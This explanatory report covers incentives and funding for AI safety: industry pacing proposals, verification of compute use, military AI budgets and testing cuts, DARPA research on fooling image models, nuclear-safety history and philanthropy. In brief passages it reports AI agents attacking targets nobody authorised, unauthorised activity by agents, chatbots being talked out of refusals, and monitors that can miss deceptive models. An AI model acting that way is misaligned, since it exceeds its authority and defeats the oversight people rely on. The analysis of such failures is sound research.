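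Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the idea on September 12 and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a group of agents could attack targets nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment research.

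Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

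On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law that would make some of this compulsory. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its main parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and the government could block both releases and training.
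- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
- The law would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for global action.

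These appeals fit the race models well. A company that wants to be careful but fears losing has a reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out that such a request can be self-interested, because common limits also spare the company the cost of keeping up with its rivals.

In a strict prisoner's dilemma, no company would slow down alone, but some have. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and it now waits 14 days before using a new model for capability research. Short delays may do a leading company little harm and may also help it recruit. Amodei writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this a "race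 to the top", but this is his own account of his company's influence, and Trout cites a growing number of reports that leading developers have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic waits 14 days on its own, but its chief executive apparently thinks the whole industry should wait 60 to 90. We would expect this gap if competition limits how careful a company can be. It is weak evidence, however, because Anthropic would not have to wait longer unless the proposal became law, and the law would delay its competitors too.

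#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. In September he had told CBS News that concern about AI harming people was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also argued that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

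A company can slow down alone, but the opening example shows why it might want others to join it. If both companies in the first table are fast and one becomes careful, its expected earnings fall from $40 billion to $23.75 billion, while the chance of a catastrophe falls only from 20% to about 16%. If both become careful, each earns more and the chance falls to 5%.

Sacks made a more specific objection in October to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but expected the threshold to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. That is a sensible worry about any fixed threshold. If computing became 30% cheaper every year, a training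 run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million in five years, and many small companies that could then afford one would face rules designed for much richer competitors.

Raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow would answer this objection. The charge of capture is also less convincing against other parts of Amodei's plan. A waiting period for models much more capable than earlier ones would mainly delay the leading companies, and a government power to block training could hurt them more than anyone else. The details of a rule matter more than the motive of the company that proposes it, because a rule can benefit that company and still make the public safer.

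*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and have promised comprehensive legislation, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek he expected the Trump administration to veto it.

#### The subscribers' lawsuit

An agreement between the companies themselves might be illegal. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they offer customers, and the plaintiffs say an agreement to develop AI more slowly does that by making their subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is the exchange of public endorsements on September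 12, though they trace the coordination to the July letter.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving AI safety to private agreements between profit-seeking companies would itself be dangerous. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government to permit such talks between companies.

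The court must decide whether the public statements amount to an agreement, but the suit still makes it riskier for the companies to make one another specific promises, such as a minimum safety budget. In the race models, however, a promise is useful only if it is specific enough for a rival to rely on. Legislation avoids this conflict, which may be one reason the companies' heads were asking for it by November.

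### Moving compute to safety research

Slowing capability research doesn't automatically shift resources to safety research. Dean and Larsen illustrate pacing with an invented company that cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%. The share used to serve customers rises from about 21% to 51%. That takes up 30 of the 46 percentage points freed, leaving at most 16 for safety research, monitoring and everything else.

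Gan asks where more compute should come from for safety research to reduce the risk of a permanent loss of human control. In his baseline, a company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts.

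Part of this danger accumulates every month that a model of a given capability is in use, and part comes from each increase in capability, no matter how slowly the company makes it. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both parts. A slowdown gives safety researchers more time, but it also adds months in which the first part accumulates.

The slowdown is also smaller than the cut in compute. In Gan's model, progress depends on the square root of the compute used for capability research. Cutting capability research from 66% to 20% of compute, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would therefore leave progress at about 55% of its former speed.

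Gan's regulator tries to minimize the probability of a catastrophe under two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no new capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Within those limits, the regulator can lower the probability from 75% at full speed to 51% by taking compute from customers and spending more of it early. If the probability at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%.

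These two results describe almost the same improvement. If *H* is the danger added up over the whole period, the probability of a catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

In both cases, the extra safety research removes about half of the accumulated danger, *H*. When the probability falls from 75% to 51%, *H* falls from 1.39 to 0.71, and when the probability falls from 25% to 14%, *H* falls from 0.29 to 0.15.

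That half follows from Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, so the model isn't evidence that it works that well. Gan describes the numbers as a conditional scenario built from judgments about risk, but they do give a sense of proportion. Someone who believed catastrophe was 75% likely would hardly accept a 51% chance, and would want a much longer delay or no such AI at all.

#### Who gives up the compute

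In Gan's baseline, taking compute for safety research from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research, because slowing capability research would make customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed up once the company reaches its capability goal. Cutting capability research as well would lower the probability of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

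Capability research becomes the cheaper source of compute when it uses more than about 64% of a company's total, because the same cut delays a larger research program less. Gan notes that, according to one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, capability research is the cheaper source. It also becomes cheaper when the compute freed at the end can't easily serve customers, or when customers have already given up a lot of compute.

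The regulator should also shift compute to safety research early. Knowledge gained early reduces the danger for the rest of the period, and customers lose less because early models are weaker.

Gan's model contains only one company, with a fixed deadline in place of a rival that might overtake it, so it leaves out the problem that the race models describe. If the value of a service rises with the square root of the compute behind it, as Gan assumes, a steady 11.5% loss of value means giving customers about 22% less compute. Their share of the company's compute falls from 45% to roughly 35%, and the share for safety research grows from 5% to about 15%. A company that did this alone would offer a worse service than its competitors. Customers could leave, and the company would lose some of the revenue that pays for its safety research.

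#### Checking that everyone does it

A rule that binds all the companies avoids this loss only if each can trust the others to follow it. Dean and Larsen's plan uses logs of what every chip does, published totals and an outside auditor. They recommend that companies publish the totals in documents where false statements carry penalties. Companies could first publish them in the safety frameworks required by SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later in financial reports or under a new regulation with serious penalties. Executives and directors liable for the numbers would want to check them carefully before signing.

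The numbers can be wrong even if executives don't lie. If a company has promised to cut capability research, its staff may gradually find reasons to classify projects as something else, or move work to computers the log doesn't cover. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to state explicitly that they have done neither. They also warn that a small group of employees could deceive the company's own leaders.

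The same logs could help enforce a waiting period like Amodei's. They record which AI agent started each research job, so an auditor could look for jobs started by a new model during its waiting period. Customer traffic would be harder to check, because the company keeps no transcripts under some customers' contracts.

Verification is useful even if no company plans to cheat. In the second table at the start of this section, each company prefers to be careful as long as the other is, and races only because it can't be sure the other will be. Reliable logs could be enough to reassure them. In the first table, each company would gain by cheating even with reliable logs, so the agreement would also need penalties.

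### Competition or disbelief?

A low safety budget doesn't show whether a company is responding to competition or doubts the danger. In the first table, a company that takes the danger seriously and has a rival spends 10% on safety, and a company that thinks the danger is imaginary would do the same. Their choices would differ only if the rival disappeared. The worried company would then choose to be careful, because it expects $95 billion that way and $80 billion by being fast. The other company would expect $100 billion either way, so it would have no reason to pay for extra safety.

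The most direct evidence would be the share of its resources a developer devotes to safety, before and after its lead over rivals changes. If competition is the main constraint, the share should rise when the developer pulls ahead and fall when a rival catches up. If managers don't believe in the danger, it should hardly change. Nobody can run this test yet, because developers haven't published these shares over time.

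Competition is a poor excuse for neglecting precautions that require almost no time or money. For example, OpenAI could have passed on its staff's May 2026 warning about unauthorized activity by its agents without falling behind its rivals. Its failure to do so looks more like carelessness or a low estimate of the danger, though staff who are hurrying to keep up with a rival also make more mistakes.

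Public warnings from company heads suggest that they believe in the danger, but the warnings are weaker evidence than they seem because they require little sacrifice and can also impress investors with the product's power. Support for a rule that would cost the company money is more convincing, especially if it continues after legislators close the loopholes. Internal documents would be better still. If the subscribers' suit goes forward, the plaintiffs may obtain messages in which executives discuss what they would do if their rivals slowed down.

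Managers may also believe in the danger but doubt that more money would reduce it. In that case, safety researchers would have the resources they ask for and few ideas for using more. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, refused the Superalignment team chips it asked for, but Kahn's account doesn't show whether they did so because of competitors or because they thought the work unimportant.

A law that limited capability research at every company would distinguish between these explanations better than anything available now. If the law capped that research at 20% of compute and auditors confirmed that everyone complied, no company could move faster by neglecting safety research. Companies would still compete for customers, so some of the freed compute would go to serving them. But if safety research stayed at the legal minimum even where customers already had all the compute they wanted, fear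 of losing the race could not explain it.

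## What armed forces fund and what they leave out

An army has a stronger reason than a company to pay for reliable AI, because it may lose its own soldiers when a weapon fails, while a company may lose a customer when its chatbot fails. The weapon might fire at the wrong moment, misread sensor data, or fail to stop when ordered. An enemy will also search for such flaws and exploit them.

Congress set up an independent test office in the Pentagon in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed its tests. The office checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense.

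### DARPA's research on AI that is hard to fool

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early research for the Pentagon, started a program in 2019 called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) illustrated the danger with a self-driving car whose software read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, though a person could easily have read the sign. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office responsible, gave the military example of a carefully designed sticker that can make a system mistake a tank for a school bus.

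An attacker designs such a trick by solving a small mathematical problem. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label, and *L* a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for the change *δ* that makes

*L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*)

as large as possible, while keeping *δ* too small for a person to notice or confining it to the area of a sticker. A common defense is to generate many altered images and train the model to label them correctly. But a model that has learned to ignore faint noise may still fall for a sticker. DARPA's *GARD* describes most defenses of the time as effective only against particular attacks. The program was meant to find defenses against broad categories of attack, and a theory of why models are vulnerable.

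GARD's most visible results are tools for testing. Researchers from Google, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Two Six Technologies produced training materials, a collection of photographed stickers that fool object detectors, and a virtual testbed called Armory. According to DARPA (2021), Armory lets researchers try a defense against known attacks and then vary the scenario to see whether the defense still works. The program also improved an existing software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which covers deceptive inputs as well as attacks that corrupt a model's training data, copy the model, or reveal what data it was trained on.

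All of this is free for civilian developers to use, so GARD is a case of military money paying for a public good. But the program was small. The Pentagon requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending and DARPA was handing the tools to the Pentagon's central AI office. The tools also help developers measure a weakness more than remove it. In a related problem, users can still sometimes talk chatbots out of refusing requests.

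A later DARPA program paid for defensive research of wider use. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 with $29.5 million in prizes, teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in the open-source software that hospitals, banks and utilities rely on. According to DARPA, the systems in the final found 86% of the flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 68%. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. The finalists agreed to release their systems for anyone to use. The Pentagon uses the same open-source software, so it benefits along with other users.

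DARPA also runs much larger AI efforts that are hard to classify. The agency has invested more than $2 billion since 2018 in a campaign called AI Next, and the White House requested $310 million for its successor, AI Forward, in fiscal 2025. DefenseScoop quotes the official aim of AI Forward as "trustworthy technology that operates reliably" and meets national security needs. Both a drone that navigates without a satellite signal and a method for catching a model that deceives its operators would fit that description, but only the method would count as safety research in the sense used here.

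### Money requested, approved and spent

The US Department of Defense, which the administration now also calls the Department of War, requested $102.5 billion for AI and autonomous systems in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Of this, $53.6 billion is for drones and defenses against them, $46 billion for computing infrastructure, $2.4 billion for a mostly classified effort called AI-enabled deterrence, and $500 million for showcase AI projects. The Belfer Center forecast that military AI spending worldwide would reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because much of the American request would buy aircraft, boats and logistics sites that the forecast may not count as AI.

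After an administration requests money, Congress has to provide it, the Pentagon has to commit it to contracts, and contractors are paid later still. The administration asked for the $102.5 billion through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that two leading Republican senators doubted in June that such a bill could pass. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, replied that if it failed, the department might cut expensive traditional weapons to protect its drone purchases.

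| Money | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI and autonomy, fiscal 2027 | $102.5 billion | Requested through reconciliation |
| Autonomous and robotic systems, October 2026 call | About $50 billion | Requested through reconciliation |
| Drones and counter-drone systems, Senate bill for 2027 | $6.2 billion | Proposed by a committee |
| Autonomous warfare and counter-drone groups, House bill for 2027 | $2.4 billion | Proposed by a committee |
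| Central test office's account, 2027 | $112 million | Requested |
| Central test office's account, 2026 | $336 million | Approved by Congress |
| Central test office's account, 2025 | $349 million | Actual |

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the $50 billion figure in a speech on October 14. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, treats it as separate from the 2027 request but notes that the budget documents don't show whether the two overlap. Adding it to the $102.5 billion could count the same drones twice.

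The administration wants about $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones, up from $225 million in 2026, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Congressional committees have proposed much less. The Senate bill would add $3 billion for the group, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The House Appropriations Committee says it would give the group $1 billion. Congress had not passed either of the main defense bills for 2027 when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them.

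Even approved money can take a long time to spend. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's money. The committee prefers steady annual funding to one-time sums. One-time money suits buying drones better than it suits safety testing, which needs a permanent staff because engineers have to test a drone's software again after every major update.

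#### Looking for safety in the accounts

None of the categories in the $102.5 billion request is for safety. The closest is $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", which covers software that lets drones work together, the controls people use to direct them, and tests of both. If all of it went to testing, testing would make up 4.4% of the request. The true share could be lower, because most of the category may fund new capabilities, or higher, because other categories probably include tests too.

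Another $14.4 billion of the request is for defense against enemy drones, including protection for more than 250 sites. This would protect people from harmful uses of AI, but most of the money would buy equipment rather than research. It would also protect the military's own people and property, which is the kind of safety an army has most reason to fund.

The Pentagon's only account devoted to independent testing covers all weapons, with or without AI. According to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a list of the Pentagon's research and development budget, that account received about 24 cents of every $100 for research and development in 2025 and 16 cents in 2026, and would receive 3 cents under the 2027 request. The share would fall so far because the Pentagon wants to cut the account by two-thirds while raising research and development from $210 billion to $344 billion.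 Spending on live-fire tests, which show whether crews would survive a hit, would fall from $108 million to $11 million. These figures leave out the tests that the Army, Navy and Air Force pay for themselves.

The 2027 request would also cut funding for early research. Basic research would fall from $2.4 billion to $2.1 billion and applied research from $7.9 billion to $6.1 billion, though DARPA's total would rise slightly, to $5 billion. In 2026 the Army had $68 million for three research programs with "artificial intelligence and machine learning" in their names, and the 2027 request contains nothing for any of them. The Army may have moved the work to other programs, and an outsider can't tell from the budget whether any of it concerned safety.

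In June 2026 a memorandum from President Trump made "assurance" one of four pillars of AI policy for national security. However, the emergency budget request that followed had no dedicated money for AI software of any kind, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026). Adam Lackey's company sells such software to the military, as he discloses.

### Speed and testing

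Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026 describes military AI as a race, stating that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). It doesn't define alignment, so "imperfect alignment" may mean AI systems that don't do what their users intend, or merely offices that don't agree with one another. Either way, Hegseth tells commanders to accept more mistakes in return for speed.

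The strategy lists test and evaluation among its "blockers", along with contracting rules and security approvals. It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Its goal is to have the newest AI models in military use within 30 days of their public release. A three-month evaluation that started at release would then finish about two months after the model entered use. Officials are to measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but the unclassified text includes no instruction to count accidents or near misses.

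The argument for hurrying is serious. Soldiers may die waiting for a better defense against drones, and early users find faults that a test range would miss. Suppose a new system for shooting down drones would save ten soldiers a month, but has a 20% chance of a flaw that would kill 50 soldiers before anyone noticed. Testing it for three months would prevent an expected ten deaths among soldiers, but 30 soldiers the system would have saved would die during the delay, so a commander who counts only soldiers' deaths should skip the test.

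If the same flaw would also kill 200 civilians, testing would prevent an expected 50 deaths in all and would then be worth the delay. Even a careful commander can test too little by giving civilian deaths less weight than soldiers' deaths.

#### The cuts to the test office

In May 2025, before the strategy, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the independent test office. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, he thought the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of good weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, about 0.3% of the 2027 request for AI and autonomy.

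The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganization streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. A letter to Hegseth from members of the congressional armed services committees, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), quotes the details. The testing office's civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, while the number of weapons programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173, so each civilian post covered about 5.8 programs, up from 2.1. For about two months the staff also had no access to the central store of test data, because Hegseth had ended the contract with the institute that managed it.

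GAO warned that the cuts raise the risk of delivering weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Documenting them matters because an army can cope with a weakness it knows about. Commanders who know that a drone confuses ambulances with supply trucks can keep it away from roads that ambulances use. If nobody has tested for the mistake, they will discover it when they use the drone.

The office may be less likely to oversee new AI systems than older kinds of weapon. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the Pentagon's fast route for prototypes, called the middle tier of acquisition. GAO was concerned that the armed services might be using fast routes to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

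Congress has partly resisted the cuts. ArcaMax reports that Congress approved about $18 million more for testing in 2026 than the administration had requested, and expressed concern about the loss of staff. That shows some political demand for testing, but money can't quickly replace specialists who have left.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy also requires AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to add this wording to contracts and ordered the department to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications.

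Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented against a major American technology company.

The Pentagon has a reasonable point that Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and that a commander can't plan an operation around a supplier that might object to it. A model that refused a lawful request during a battle could also put soldiers in danger, so from the Pentagon's point of view, a refusal is a reliability failure.

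But the objections to the two disputed uses are different. Amodei argued publicly in February that current frontier models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A cautious buyer should welcome that kind of warning from a supplier, and testing could help settle whether it is correct. Research on reliability wouldn't answer the objection to surveillance, because a model that monitors millions of citizens without error is more dangerous to them than one that makes mistakes.

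The dispute also affects what other developers will fund, because a company that funds restrictions on harmful uses now knows that one of its largest potential customers may punish it for doing so. Demand from customers can lead developers to fund safeguards, but in this dispute the customer used its buying power to remove them.

### The strike on the school in Minab

AI can help an army attack quickly. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, although many people were working at once and may have spent much longer on each.

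One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, warnings that the military ignored, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26, nearly nine months after the war began. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The software reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei told The Next Web in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

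Each suggested cause calls for a different remedy. If an old database listed the building as a military site, the military needs to keep its data current, because even a flawless AI model would have made the same mistake. If analysts approved targets because the software had ranked them highly, the military needs research on how people use such advice, and perhaps a limit on how many targets one person may approve in an hour. If officers ignored a warning, the fault lay mainly with the command. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say which remedy to fund without its findings.

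A conventional test might have missed all three problems, because the weapon may have worked as designed and hit the place it was aimed at. No American soldier died because of the error, so it isn't the kind of failure that armies notice most readily. The strike did damage the United States' reputation and waste a munition, which gives commanders some reason to prevent another one. But the families in Minab had the most at stake, and they have no influence over the Pentagon's budget.

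### Nuclear weapons and the wait for safety devices

Nuclear weapons are a strong test of the claim that armies pay for safety out of self-interest. An accidental explosion at an American base or on an American bomber would kill mostly Americans, so the armed forces should have quickly adopted any device that prevented one.

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. One bomb went through most of its arming steps. An engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' electrical systems, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs also crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. The ordinary explosives in some of those bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

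By 1972 Sandia had developed a better design, which surrounds the parts that set off the bomb with a barrier to electricity. A "strong link" in the barrier lets power through only after it receives a distinctive signal that a fire or short circuit is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" contains a part that the bomb needs to explode. In a fire, that part fails before the strong link can give way, which disables the bomb.

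The first weapon with this design entered service in 1977. In December 1990, 18 years after the design was invented, a panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell told Congress that only about half of the American stockpile had it. Only a quarter had insensitive explosives, which are much less likely to detonate in a crash or fire.

The panel attributed the slow spread of insensitive explosives mainly to military performance. These explosives contain less energy for their weight, so a warhead that uses them has to be heavier. In 1983 the Navy chose a more sensitive explosive for the warhead of its new Trident II missile because the safer one would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) also cites money and fear of failure. Refitting old weapons competed for funds with buying new ones, and officers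 worried that an extra safety device might stop a bomb from working in a war. No accident had caused a nuclear explosion, so the danger was easy to discount.

Electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons also spread unevenly. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases around 1960 were alarmed to find American nuclear weapons lightly guarded, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for weapons in Europe. Missiles on American submarines had no comparable lock until the 1990s, because the Navy wanted crews to be able to fire if an attack cut them off from Washington.

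This history counts against relying on self-interest to prevent rare disasters, even when the disaster would strike the military's own country. Much of the pressure for safer weapons came from people outside the armed services, including laboratory engineers, members of Congress and a president. Some evidence points the other way. The Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air soon after the crash in Greenland, and no American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion.

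The comparison probably makes the prospects for AI look better than they are. Sandia's engineers knew which parts had to stay isolated and could burn a sample to see what happened. AI researchers have no equivalent of the strong link. The closest they have is monitoring a model's behavior, and current monitors can miss things. If a proven device took 18 years to reach half the stockpile, unproven methods that slow down an AI system will be harder to get adopted.

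### Rivalry between states

Rivalry changes how officials value time. In the drone defense example, the delay for testing leads to 30 soldiers' deaths only because officials expect the enemy to kill ten a month. If the true number were three, nine soldiers would die during the delay, and testing would be worthwhile even for a commander who counts only soldiers' lives. The estimate depends on officials' beliefs about the enemy, and they have good reasons to assume the worst. The Senate Appropriations Committee justifies its record defense bill partly by citing the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which it describes as increasingly aligned.

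Military rivalry also encourages some safety research. An army with a capable rival expects attacks on its AI systems and will pay for research that makes them harder to deceive or hack, as DARPA did with GARD. But rivalry reduces the demand for precautions that take time, such as long trials, and for limits on use that an enemy might not follow.

A state that finds a dangerous flaw in a common type of AI model may keep quiet so that it can exploit the flaw in other countries' systems. But states sometimes want their rivals to be safer. In the early 1960s, American officials publicly described the locks on their nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans. States have the same reason to share safety methods for AI systems that might start a war by mistake.

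China's military publishes no breakdown of its AI spending, and most outside estimates come from procurement notices. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. That figure is six years old and leaves out secret contracts, so it is a poor guide to current spending, and it doesn't show how much went to safety.

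Chinese defense experts do worry about AI's reliability. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), from the same center, Sam Bresnick read dozens of their articles. Many of the experts doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for the battlefield, and some thought their own military lacked the data and testing it would need. They want AI weapons to work, and their concerns resemble American ones. This suggests that each side may be overestimating how fast the other can safely deploy AI weapons. If American officials believed these experts, they could allow more time for testing.

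The two governments have agreed on at least one limit. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement includes no way to verify compliance. But both sides give up little by it, since neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and it addresses the danger they share most equally.

### Soldiers, civilians and everyone else

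Armies spend most readily on preventing failures that would hurt them, and some of that work also protects civilians. For example, a system that recognizes tanks more accurately will attack fewer buses by mistake.

The overlap ends when a system does what its user wants and harms someone else. Precautions against that usually come from law. The annual defense policy bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would require autonomous weapons to comply with the law of armed conflict, keep records of how they select targets, and let people supervise and stop them. Such records help an army improve its weapons, but they are even more valuable to investigators after a strike like the one in Minab. The bill assigns the checking of these weapons against clever enemies to the same test office that would lose two-thirds of its budget. Liang considers the bill's passage uncertain,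 and the House version leaves more of the details to the Pentagon.

Harm to the whole world gets less attention in military budgets, partly because no single commander is responsible for preventing it. The Senate bill would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but not to choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed forbidding that use in a separate bill.

The Super Intelligence Force, a new government body, first met in October 2026 and took up some of the wider dangers. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it commissioned an assessment of the risks from AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, and asked Emil Michael to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. Both measures are useful and inexpensive. The assessment could show which dangers need research that neither companies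 nor commanders would fund, but it doesn't pay for that research.

Michael is to collect reports of AI failures, but his other duties may interfere. The January strategy gives his office the Barrier Removal Board, so he also leads the effort to waive rules that slow AI down. He may learn from the reports which rules are worth keeping, but every serious incident will also be an argument against the speed his department has asked for.

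Congress may create another source of information about AI failures. The Senate bill includes a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and the House bill has a reporting program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee. Aviation became safer partly because airlines and pilots report near misses to people who can compare them, and similar reporting could make AI safer. Civilian developers would benefit only if the Pentagon published what it learned, but by the end of July 2026 it had removed the test office's unclassified annual reports from that office's website.

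## Philanthropic and government money for safety research

Donors and governments can pay for safety research that neither customers nor the military have asked for. In 2025 the main donors gave about half a billion dollars for work on AI risks, and they expected to give far more in 2026. But much of these donors' wealth is in shares of the companies whose products the researchers study.

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, considers AI safety a natural job for philanthropy because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Berger whether organizations like Redwood Research, a nonprofit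 that studies how to control AI systems that may misbehave, would exist without donations, and Berger said they clearly would not. He was talking about his own grants, but his answer is consistent with the standard economic view that markets underfund public goods.

### Money granted and money promised

The table separates what the main funders gave for AI safety in 2025 from what they had given or planned by the summer of 2026.

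| Funder | Granted in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $400 million | Perhaps $1 billion expected |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | Over $60 million | About $177 million in the first half |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn | About $35 million | $20–40 million planned |
| Schmidt Sciences, financed by Eric and Wendy Schmidt | About $10 million | Perhaps $20 million expected |
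| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $130 million in grants announced; $1 billion planned for all causes |

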